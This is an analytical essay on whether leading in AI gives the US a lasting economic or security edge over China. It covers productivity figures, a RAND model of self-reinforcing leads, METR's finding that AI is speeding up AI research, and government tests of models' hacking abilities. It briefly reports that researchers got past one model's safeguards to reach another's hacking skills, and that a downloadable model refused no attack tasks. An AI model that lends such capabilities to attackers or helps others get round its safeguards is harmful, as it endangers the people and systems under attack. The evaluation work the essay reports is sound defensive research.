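Output per hour in American businesses outside farming rose at an annualised rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output rose while hours worked did not change. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, suggests this could explain why companies have hired so few people despite strong GDP growth.

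A single quarter is weak evidence, because productivity growth varies from quarter to quarter and the estimates are revised. Productivity rose at a rate of only 2.1 percent in the second quarter, and the first estimate for the third quarter, a month before the revision, was 3.6 percent. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate for the third quarter of 2025 from 4.9 to 5.2 percent, and it must have lowered it since, or the latest quarter would not be the fastest since 2020. Revisions of this size are larger than the whole yearly effect in most of the forecasts.

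Over a longer period, the size of the gain depends on the baseline. Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year in the previous business cycle, from 2007 to 2019. Over almost seven years, that difference has made output per hour about 5 percent higher than it would have been on the old trend. That is in the same range as the 6.7 percent PwC expected North America to gain from AI-driven productivity by 2030. But compared with the average since 1947, 2.2 percent a year, the gain is less than 1 percent.

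The improvement over the slower trend is just more than two standard errors if productivity varies by a point a year. Allowing for uncertainty in the trend itself raises that threshold from about 0.8 points to almost one, and the improvement falls short of it. The period also began three years before ChatGPT was released. Manufacturing productivity was slightly lower in the third quarter than a year before, so whatever is raising American productivity has not yet had much effect in factories. The figures are consistent with a gain from AI of the size Goldman Sachs predicted, but also with no gain from AI.

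China has no comparable figure for 2026. Its statistics bureau publishes output per worker once a year, so the 2026 result should appear in early 2027. That measure also changes when people work longer hours. The Council describes Chinese growth as slowing after decades of rapid expansion. PwC was forecasting the effect of AI with everything else unchanged, and China has also had a property slump and a shrinking workforce, so the slowdown does not refute the forecast. But a gain of 26.1 percent over 13 years would average 1.8 extra points of growth a year, with the largest gains late in the period. If PwC was right, China should by now be growing noticeably faster than its other problems would suggest.

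Investors have become less confident. The Nasdaq Composite, an American index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5 percent on 5 November 2026, to about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters listed worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

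Share prices measure expected profits, which are a small part of what a country gains from a technology. If competition drives down the price of AI, shareholders lose and the companies that use it benefit, so the fall in share prices could be compatible with large gains in productivity. The fall is more worrying for GDP in the short term, because companies that find it harder to raise money may build fewer data centres. Their spending has been adding to growth, and a decline would subtract from it. That decline would reveal very little about whether AI makes workers more productive.

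### Separating a first mover's gain from shared growth

None of these figures would establish a first-mover advantage, even if AI clearly caused the gains. If AI raises GDP by 7 percent in both the United States and China, the only benefit of being first is the extra income the leader received while the other country was catching up.

That income can be substantial. Suppose the leader starts to gain 0.7 percent a year now, the follower starts three years later, and each gains for ten years, ending up 7 percent richer. The leader is about 2 percent ahead for most of that time, and the gap closes in year 13. The leader's extra income totals 21 percent of one year's GDP (three years at 7 percent). If the head start is only seven months, the average American lead in frontier models, the total is about 4 percent, and that assumes companies start using each new model as soon as it appears. A lasting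 advantage would be a gap that remained after year 13.

Such a gap is hard to detect in national growth figures. Growth varies randomly in both countries, so if their ups and downs are unrelated, detecting a gap takes twice as long as detecting a gain of the same size in one country. If the leader gains 7 percent over ten years and the follower 5 percent, the difference is 0.19 points a year and would take about 220 years to detect. Even the much larger gap PwC forecast between China and North America would take 14 years, a year longer than the forecast covered. These times would be somewhat shorter if shocks such as a global recession hit both countries, because their effects would partly cancel out in the comparison.

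Faster growth in a conveniently chosen group of countries is not good evidence of gains from AI either. The Council points out that members of the Pax Silica partnership grew by an average of 2.5 percent a year between late 2022 and late 2025, compared with 1.1 percent for the G7. But the partnership began only in December 2025, so it cannot have caused the growth. Several G7 countries are also members, and the group includes fast-growing economies such as Singapore.

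A better approach is to compare industries within each country. Gambacorta and colleagues do this with a method from a 1998 study by Rajan and Zingales. A tax cut or a recession affects the whole economy, so if software and finance speed up relative to construction and farming, AI becomes a more likely explanation. Researchers can then compare these differences across countries. If industries highly exposed to AI grow two percentage points faster than other industries in the country that adopted AI early, but only one point faster in the one that adopted it late, the extra point may be a gain from moving early.

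As in a comparison of early and late factories, the gap would have to remain once the late country used AI as widely as the early one. Researchers would also have to rule out differences in skills, capital and regulation as the cause. Finding the mechanism would help too. For instance, American companies might have kept foreign customers they won while their Chinese rivals lacked comparable tools.

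This design needs figures on AI use, hours and output that are comparable between the two countries, and the existing surveys of AI use are not comparable. It would also miss gains that spread from exposed industries to the rest of the economy, such as cheaper software for farmers. It could therefore show who gained from being early, but not the total effect on GDP.

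## A model of when a lead grows instead of fading

If a follower eventually uses AI as widely and as well as the leader, moving first brings only the extra income earned in the meantime. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, which RAND published in February 2026, Sytsma examines the conditions under which the follower would never catch up. The study is useful mainly because it replaces a general worry about runaway leads with conditions that researchers could check.

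A decisive economic advantage is a state in which feedback makes an early lead in AI grow until the follower can no longer restore the balance. For instance, the leader's AI might help its researchers build better AI, or bring in money that pays for more chips. A lead that shrinks every year is not a decisive economic advantage, even if it is tenfold, but a 10 percent lead that keeps growing might be.

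Sytsma adapted the idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2014 described a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for "complete world domination". Sceptics reply that imitation and investment by rivals have always eroded technological leads. Sytsma's model covers only income, and a country could become far richer than its rival without trying to dominate it.

### Four gaps and how they change

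The model has a leader, a follower and four gaps between them. The technology gap, T, is how much more each unit of work produces in the leader's economy because of better technology. The deployment gap, D, compares how much each country's use of AI adds to its workforce. If a country runs one AI agent for every four people, and each agent does the work of two people, its effective workforce is 1.5 times its human one. The hardware gap, H, compares the computing capacity available to run AI. The capital gap, K, compares other equipment and buildings per person.

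Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio. Zero means the countries are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gap in income per person, Y, is then

Y = 0.3K + 0.7(T + D).

The 0.3 is the share of income that goes to owners of capital. Suppose the leader's technology is 20 percent better and its effective workforce is 10 percent larger, but both countries have the same capital per person. The leader is then 21 percent richer. If investors respond by building more factories there, K rises until it equals T + D, and the leader becomes 32 percent richer.

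Three equations describe how the gaps change each year, with a prime mark for the yearly change:

T′ = φ + λ₁T + β × min(D, H)

D′ = ξ + ρT + λ₂D − τ × max(D − H, 0)

H′ = ψ + μY + λ₃H

The first term in each equation (φ, ξ or ψ) is the first mover's head start, which lasts between three and 24 months in Sytsma's simulations and then fades. Each of the three λ terms is the effect of a gap on itself. It is negative when imitation, saturated markets or the follower's investment tend to close the gap. For example, a λ₁ of −0.14 would halve the technology gap in about five years if nothing else affected it.

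The other terms link the gaps to one another. Running AI on a large scale produces data and experience that improve the technology, at a rate β. The leader can learn only from AI that it has the hardware to run, so the equation uses whichever is smaller, D or H. Better technology leads to wider use, at a rate ρ. When the leader tries to deploy more than its hardware allows, the shortage reduces deployment, at a rate τ. A richer country can afford more hardware, and μ is the strength of that effect.

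Sytsma models capital (K) in two ways. In the fast version, investment adjusts immediately. In the slow version, K closes 7 to 12 percent of its remaining gap with Y each year. If hardware is plentiful, slow investment only delays the income gap, because K does not affect technology or deployment.

### Three ways for a lead to keep growing

The head start eventually ends, so a lead can last only if the feedback is strong enough. The simplest case is AI that speeds up AI research, which makes λ₁ positive if it adds to the lead faster than the follower's copying reduces it. Suppose each year's worth of progress makes a country's research 25 percent faster. A leader that is one year ahead then gains another quarter of a year annually. If copying reduces the lead by 14 percent each year, λ₁ is 0.25 − 0.14 = 0.11, and the lead grows. If each year's worth of progress makes research only 10 percent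 faster, λ₁ is −0.04, and the lead fades unless something else sustains it.

A lead can also grow through learning from deployment, even if copying steadily erodes the technology gap. If hardware is plentiful and the technology and deployment gaps decay at rates of 0.14 and 0.20 a year, the lead grows when β × ρ is greater than 0.14 × 0.20, or 0.028.

Suppose the technology gap is 1 and ρ is 0.2. Better technology then adds 0.2 a year to the deployment gap, just enough to keep the deployment gap at 1. If β is 0.1, deployment adds 0.1 a year to the technology gap, but copying removes 0.14, so the lead shrinks. If β is 0.2, deployment adds 0.2 a year, which is more than copying removes, so the lead grows.

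| | Weaker learning | Stronger learning |
|---|---|---|
| β × ρ | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
| Threshold | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Long-run change in the lead | −2.5% a year | +3.2% a year |
| Time to halve or double | Halves in 27 years | Doubles in 22 years |

A growing lead and a fading one would be hard to tell apart for many years. With stronger learning, a leader that was 20 percent richer than its follower would be about 42 percent richer after 20 years, and would need a century to become a hundred times richer. With weaker learning, the lead would not be decisive, but it would still bring extra income for decades.

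Income reinvested in hardware matters when computing capacity is scarce. The leader can then deploy only as much AI as it has hardware to run, so the deployment gap follows the hardware gap. More hardware brings more learning, which improves technology, which raises income, which pays for more hardware. With fast investment, the lead grows if

β × μ > technology decay × (hardware decay − μ).

The last bracket is smaller than the ordinary decay because hardware raises income directly, and some of that income funds more hardware. Suppose β is 0.2 and the technology and hardware gaps decay at rates of 0.14 and 0.20. If μ is 0.05, the two sides are 0.010 and 0.021, and the lead fades. If μ is 0.1, they are 0.020 and 0.014, and the lead grows at about 2.3 percent a year. But 0.1 is the top of Sytsma's range and represents wartime-scale mobilisation.

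### The 4,000 simulations

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma drew 4,000 sets of them at random from wide ranges and ran the model for 20 years with each set. The main measure of an extreme outcome was a hundredfold gap in income. To open that gap within 20 years from an equal start, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. Among the forecasts of partial automation that the Council of Economic Advisers collected, the highest gain for the United States was 3.8 points a year.

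The gap reached a hundredfold in 51 percent of the runs, a share that ranged from 39 to 62 percent depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In another 28 percent, the lead kept growing but stayed below that level, and the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. The lead faded in the remaining 21 percent.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common. With fast investment, the share of runs reaching a hundredfold gap rose from 46 percent with a three-month head start to 62 percent with a two-year one. But the share of leads that faded stayed near 20 percent regardless of the head start. In this model, the strength of the feedback determines whether a lead lasts.

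Nearly all the extreme cases involved AI that speeds up AI research. Of the 82 that didn't, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware and only two from learning through deployment, partly because deployment usually ran short of hardware as it grew. The median times below come from a summary essay by Sytsma, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

| | AI speeds up AI research | The other two routes |
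|---|---|---|
| Runs reaching a hundredfold gap | 1,942 | 82 |
| Median time to reach it | About 10 years | About 14.5 years |
| Prevented by weak, medium and strong denial | 3%, 6%, 12% | 30%, 68%, 93% |
| Prevented by weak, medium and strong containment | 0.3%, 0.6%, 0.8% | 10%, 15%, 19% |
| Average delay from strong denial | 1.3 years | 6.9 years |

The last three rows show what happened when the follower responded after the leader had become five times richer. "Denial" means restricting the leader's chips, supplies and infrastructure construction. "Containment" means keeping the leader's AI out of other countries through technical standards, purchasing rules and limits on platform access.

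Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. The runs in which AI sped up research fit that conclusion. In those runs, strong denial prevented about 25 percent of extreme gaps if it began early, but 12 percent if it began at a fivefold gap. The other runs fit less well, because strong denial worked about equally well at a range of early starting points, and weak denial that began at a fivefold gap prevented far fewer extreme gaps than strong denial did.

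The finding that policy can do little about self-accelerating research also depends on the strength of the policy Sytsma tested. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, which is small compared with values as high as 0.5. If the United States is the leader, China would have to be the one to cut off supplies, and its rare earths give it some leverage, but far less than the United States has through its control over advanced chips.

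### Why 51 percent of runs is not a 51 percent chance

The share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap depends on how often Sytsma drew each value. λ₁ was drawn from −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely, so the technology gap was self-reinforcing in about 62 percent of the draws. That percentage reflects a choice about which cases to explore, not experimental evidence that a self-reinforcing gap is more likely.

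This choice has a large effect. The gap reached a hundredfold in 78 percent of the roughly 2,500 runs with a positive λ₁, but in only about 5 percent of the roughly 1,500 others. Someone who gave a positive λ₁ a 20 percent chance and kept the same ranges for everything else would therefore expect a hundredfold gap in about 20 percent of cases.

The upper limit of 0.50 is itself uncertain. Sytsma began with an estimate that progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Automated research might make that progress four times as fast, adding three times 1.4. Sytsma then assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others copy it:

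3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53.

The quarter is close to a guess. The units also don't match, because 0.53 is the amount by which the gap would widen each year, while λ₁ multiplies the existing gap. The two give the same result only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Using 0.53 as λ₁ makes the gap widen more slowly than the calculation implies if the lead is smaller than that, and faster if it is larger.

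The random draws are also independent of one another. In reality, a country that deploys AI widely may be easier to copy, or one that earns more from AI may learn more from using it. These links could make extreme gaps more or less common. The simulations are good evidence that several kinds of feedback could sustain a lead, but they can't show how likely any of them is.

### What happens under other assumptions

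Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people in any job. In another version of the model, AI and human labour are imperfect substitutes, and a decisive advantage is still possible. But in that version too, enough AI can raise output without limit while the number of people stays the same.

The result would be different if some work always needed people. If humans still had to do a tenth of all work at their present speed, while AI did the rest instantly and for free, output per person could rise at most tenfold. A hundredfold income gap would also require the remaining human work to become much faster.

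The feedback is linear, so a gap twice as large has exactly twice the effect. In practice, followers may copy more intensively as they fall further behind, because they have more to gain and more to copy. In the example with stronger learning, the lead would stop growing if the rate of copying rose from 14 to 20 percent a year, because 0.20 × 0.20 equals the feedback of 0.04. The follower would then remain behind by a stable amount. Feedback could also strengthen over time, for instance if better models learned more from each user.

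The model assumes two blocs, so it leaves out other countries and nearly all trade. A real follower might rent the leader's models or buy chips from a third country. Many governments already combine American hardware with Chinese models. Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2 percent of the value they create. If that holds for AI, a follower that can buy the leader's services would get much of the benefit. A large and lasting income gap would then be much more likely if the leader refused to sell.

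The model may understate the strength of leads because it omits hardware's direct effect on research. In the model, hardware only helps a country run AI and learn from its use. But developers also need chips for experiments, so a country with far more chips can test more ideas. Sytsma considered this effect important but left it out because it is hard to separate from the others.

### A simulation in which China catches up

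Qian and Liu (2025), of Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, find a better result for the follower in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*. They simulated output in the United States and China with different roles for AI "agents", programs that carry out tasks.

When the agents only assist human workers, the United States stays ahead because it starts with higher productivity and more mature use of AI. When agents also produce on their own, Chinese output rises faster. American output is still higher in the basic version of that scenario, but Qian and Liu conclude that China could narrow the gap over the medium to long term and, under some conditions, overtake the United States.

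China's advantage comes from the number of its agents. Qian and Liu start China with 149.5 million agents and the United States with 44.5 million, based on estimates of how many people use generative AI at work. But a person who uses a chatbot is not an independent producer, and one company with enough chips could run millions of agents. Qian and Liu also assume that the number of agents China adds each year rises from 5 million to about 6 million over 20 years, because its installations of industrial robots had been accelerating. Robot installations are a poor guide to the number of software agents, which depends mostly on computing capacity, where the United States has a large lead.

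Qian and Liu's most important assumption is that the efficiency of American AI stays constant for the whole simulation while Chinese AI catches up. They base this on the average benchmark gap, which shrank from 21.7 percent at the end of 2023 to 3.4 percent a year later. They therefore assume much of the catching up that their simulation predicts. But on the Epoch Capabilities Index, American models kept improving after 2024, and their lead grew again during 2025.

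In most of Sytsma's runs, a technology lead helps the leader widen the gap, while in Qian and Liu's best scenario for China, the gap disappears. That probably explains most of the difference between their conclusions. Neither study shows which assumption is closer to the truth, so direct evidence about research is more useful than another simulation.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The most detailed evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

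*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

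Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it did not want to help other AI developers move faster. Redacting the evidence also helps protect a lead, since followers learn a great deal from what leaders publish.

If the pace of AI progress has doubled, AI must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models come from both more training compute and better methods, so if compute grows at its usual rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement rises with the square root of the work done, so researchers need to do four to nine times as much. The easiest ideas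 also run out sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, about twelvefold, but their reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of an earlier staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

Cotra's reasoning also suggests how large an effect Sytsma's model misses by leaving out compute for experiments. The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. If researchers in both countries did the same amount of work and used the same share of compute for experiments, then under the square-root rule the United States would find better methods about 2.6 times as fast. Copying those methods would let China offset at least part of that advantage.

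Researchers also need to choose which experiments to run, and choosing well matters more when compute is scarce. The think tank IFP describes a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent, compared with 23 percent for two human researchers over a similar period of five to seven days. One project with two people is a small sample, but the result suggests that AI can contribute ideas to research as well as code.

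METR's figures also allow a rough estimate of λ₁. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. If AI added almost nothing a year ago, it has since added 0.7 to an original pace of 1. Over that year Anthropic made about as much progress as it would have made in 1.9 years at the old pace, so each year's worth of progress added about 0.37 to the pace (0.7 ÷ 1.9). Subtracting a copying rate of 0.14 leaves a λ₁ of about 0.2, well within the range where a lead grows.

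The result is sensitive to the figures chosen. With METR's estimate of a 1.4-times speed-up for all developers, λ₁ would be about 0.09. With METR's lowest estimate, 1.1 times, λ₁ would be about −0.07, and the lead would fade unless deployment or hardware sustained it. The copying rate is only an assumption. Chinese developers can learn from the outputs of American models, so some of the speed-up probably reaches them sooner than the calculation allows. A positive λ₁ for one year does not show that research can keep accelerating for the 20 years that Sytsma simulated.

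Public data do not yet show a runaway lead. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's benchmarking showed no recent acceleration across the industry, according to IFP. The American lead over China on Epoch AI's index widened during 2025 but narrowed again when Kimi K3 came out. This is some evidence against a strongly positive λ₁ between the two countries, although unreleased American models could be further ahead.

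### What researchers could measure now

The sign of λ₁ matters most because it determined the outcome of most of Sytsma's runs. Researchers could estimate it by comparing the best American and Chinese models over several years and checking whether the American lead grows faster when it is already large. They could start with public scores, but companies would also need to let an independent evaluator test their unreleased models.

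AI's contribution to research can also be measured. METR has studied a public contest in which people try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1 percent improvement in speed, according to The Decoder. AI agents had made only small contributions to the contest when METR gave six AI models budgets of up to $10,000 to improve on an already very fast version. Repeating the test with each new model would show how quickly AI is becoming cheaper than people at research, though progress on one small model may not carry over to frontier models.

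A developer could measure learning from deployment, β, by training two otherwise identical models, one with data from users and one without. The existing evidence suggests the effect is weak between countries. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier even though Chinese services receive only a small share of chatbot visits. But they may have benefited indirectly from American users' data by training on American models' outputs.

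The response of users to better technology, ρ, is easier to observe. For example, visits to Chinese chatbots jumped after DeepSeek released R1, and researchers could compare visits before and after each major release. To estimate ρ, they would also need to know how much work people do with the models, because the deployment gap is about labour rather than visits.

The size of the hardware gap is fairly well known. The American advantage is about seven to one, or 2 in natural logarithms, which matches the largest hardware head start that Sytsma simulated. But in the model, hardware beyond what the economy uses adds nothing to income, and nobody has comparable figures for how much AI each economy uses.

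The strength of reinvestment, μ, is harder to estimate. Sytsma's range comes from the share of GDP that countries might spend on AI infrastructure, from 0.3 to 10 percent. American companies spent about 1.6 percent in 2025. But μ should represent how much faster the hardware gap grows when the income gap widens, which total spending does not measure.

AI companies' revenue offers a partial guide, because they spend much of it on compute. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Revenue at both Anthropic and OpenAI grew by close to 50 percent in the third quarter, or about fivefold a year. Investors still pay for part of the hardware, so growth in hardware reflects their expectations as well as income from AI. If investors stopped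 funding these companies, the amount of compute the companies kept buying would better show how far AI can pay for its own expansion.

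## Military and intelligence gains

The value of a few months' lead in AI to armed forces and intelligence agencies is best documented in computer security. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and considered too dangerous to release to the public.

### Who had Mythos Preview and what it found

Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. In June it invited about 150 more from over 15 countries, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). These included power, water and healthcare organisations. A week later it released Claude Mythos 5, also with restricted access. The US government then temporarily imposed export controls on Mythos and on the more widely available Claude Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon researchers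 had found a way past Fable's safeguards that exposed Mythos's hacking abilities.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in the first month. At launch, Anthropic had already reported serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and could have let outsiders crash servers. Another flaw, in an encryption library that billions of devices use, could have helped criminals pass off a fake bank website as the real one. Developers have since fixed both.

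Most of the flaws seem to be real. Reviewers, mainly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model had rated as serious. They found that 91 percent were genuine and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

It is less clear how much of this was due to a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of one. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at writing exploits, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. Its advantage at finding flaws is uncertain, because Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, but some of that increase probably came from searching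 harder. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

### When Chinese models came close

The first claims that China had caught up came within three months. *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reported at the end of June that a Chinese model rivalled Mythos at spotting flaws. In August Z.ai published test results for GLM-5.3 (summarised in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). The model scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of confirming known flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. But Epoch AI suspects that the best models have nearly reached the highest possible score on CyberGym, so a tie reveals little. GLM-5.3 was well behind on a harder test of writing exploits.

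Government evaluators, including Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), have run more demanding tests, in which a model must break into a simulated company network without human help. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It warned that these models might not be able to repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made.

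Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one.

| Chinese model, 2026 | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June | Level with American models 4–7 months older | AISI |
| Kimi K3, July | 17 of 32 steps (best American models: 28.5) | UK AISI and CAISI |
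| GLM-5.3, August | 54% at writing exploits (Mythos 5: 78%) | *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | Comparable to Mythos 5 | AISI |

Moonshot therefore matched Mythos 5 about four months after its release, six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and eight months after Anthropic's staff began using an early version. In June Anthropic had expected many other companies to reach this level within six to 12 months, and at least one did it sooner. Anthropic can refuse customers and block dangerous requests, but anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026), the model refused none of AISI's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

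American companies had advanced further by then, and Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's most capable model. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks AI could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, AI with a lead of four to seven months can complete tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. The United States has stayed ahead in hacking ability, but it has been the only country with each particular ability for only about half a year.

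### What a head start gives defenders and attackers

A defender with early access can fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool for finding them, but the speed of repairs limits this advantage. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who had fixed 75. More fixes were probably coming, since most of the reports were recent. Each serious flaw took about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

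Suppose a model finds 100 serious flaws in a program whose maintainers can fix ten a month. They would fix 70 before a rival gets a similar model if their head start is seven months, but only 40 if it is four. Hiring enough people to fix 25 a month would let them fix all 100 in four months, so spending on repairs can make up for a shorter lead. Users still have to install the fixes, and a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was.

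A software fix permanently protects against a flaw once everyone has installed it. But such fixes are a weak example of a national first-mover advantage, because the follower benefits too. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, which also made Firefox users in China safer. The United States gains more from repairs to systems that only it and its allies use, such as their power grids and military networks.

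An attacker has the opposite interest, since a flaw is useful only until someone fixes it. If defenders find and fix 10 percent of the remaining flaws each month, an intelligence agency that starts with 100 secret flaws has about 48 left after seven months and 28 after a year. As strong models spread, defenders should find flaws faster, and each secret flaw should lose its value sooner. But the benefit of using a flaw can last much longer than the flaw, since an agency that copies a weapon design this year still has the design if the flaw is fixed next year.

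There is no public evidence that the United States has used Mythos against another country, but Chinese officials are worried about it. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026). Chen did not allege that anyone had used either model against China.

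### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 2 December 2026, three US federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. Their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models.

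The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or naming the affected algorithms. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist quantum computers, rely on different mathematics and are unaffected.

On the same day, the US government published two assessments of the danger from encryption flaws found by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The joint assessment by three bodies found no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA's own assessment warned of "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both could be true if an attack needed resources that only a few governments have.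 State secrets would then be at risk long before ordinary bank accounts, but no public evidence confirms this explanation.

A head start in cryptography could last longer than one in finding software flaws. Developers can often fix a flaw by changing one program, but a weak cryptographic algorithm has to be replaced in every phone, bank and government system that relies on it. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved up their own switch to post-quantum cryptography, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027. Governments had set deadlines as late as 2035, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

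An intelligence agency can also store encrypted messages now and read them once it can break the encryption. Replacing the cryptography later does not protect messages already collected, so the American discoveries could bring a large and lasting gain if they are usable. But the US government is urging everyone to switch to new cryptography, which reduces what its own spies could collect in future. It presumably expects other countries to find the same weaknesses and wants American systems to be safe by then.

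Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, expects that too. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI companies. She supports disclosing dangerous findings carefully but opposes slowing the research, because that would not stop adversaries from doing it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in demand for cryptography.

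The public facts mostly support Goldwasser. Two companies separately made such discoveries within a few months, though they have not disclosed whether they found the same weaknesses. Every other research group also learned from the announcement that such weaknesses could be found. If Chinese developers are four to nine months behind here as well, they could make similar discoveries during 2027, when many organisations will still be using the old cryptography. The lag might be longer, because the American companies used models that outsiders cannot download or distil.

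### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945 and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949, so the American monopoly lasted just over four years. In July 1949, the CIA still thought that the Soviet Union would most probably have one in mid-1953.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) notes that key information leaked to Moscow from the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building its own. The United States and Britain also tried to buy up the world's uranium, much as Washington now restricts China's access to chips, but Soviet geologists found enough uranium in Eastern Europe and at home.

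The monopoly's clearest military result was helping to end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about whether the bombs or the Soviet declaration of war mattered more. Later gains are harder to identify. Gregg Herken argues in *The Winning Weapon* (1980) that American leaders expected the bomb to make Moscow more cooperative and that it did not. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more careful to avoid war but less willing to compromise, because he did not want to look frightened.

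During the American atomic monopoly, communists took power in Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. President Truman responded partly by sending B-29s, the type of bomber that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, to Britain, but these planes could not carry atomic weapons. An airlift of food and coal did more to defeat the blockade. The American arsenal was also small, with about 13 bombs in mid-1947 and 50 a year later.

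The bomb may still have brought important gains. It probably gave Western Europeans more confidence to rebuild and to form NATO in 1949, and it may have deterred a Soviet attack. Historians cannot easily test this because they would have to know what Stalin would have done if the United States had not had the bomb.

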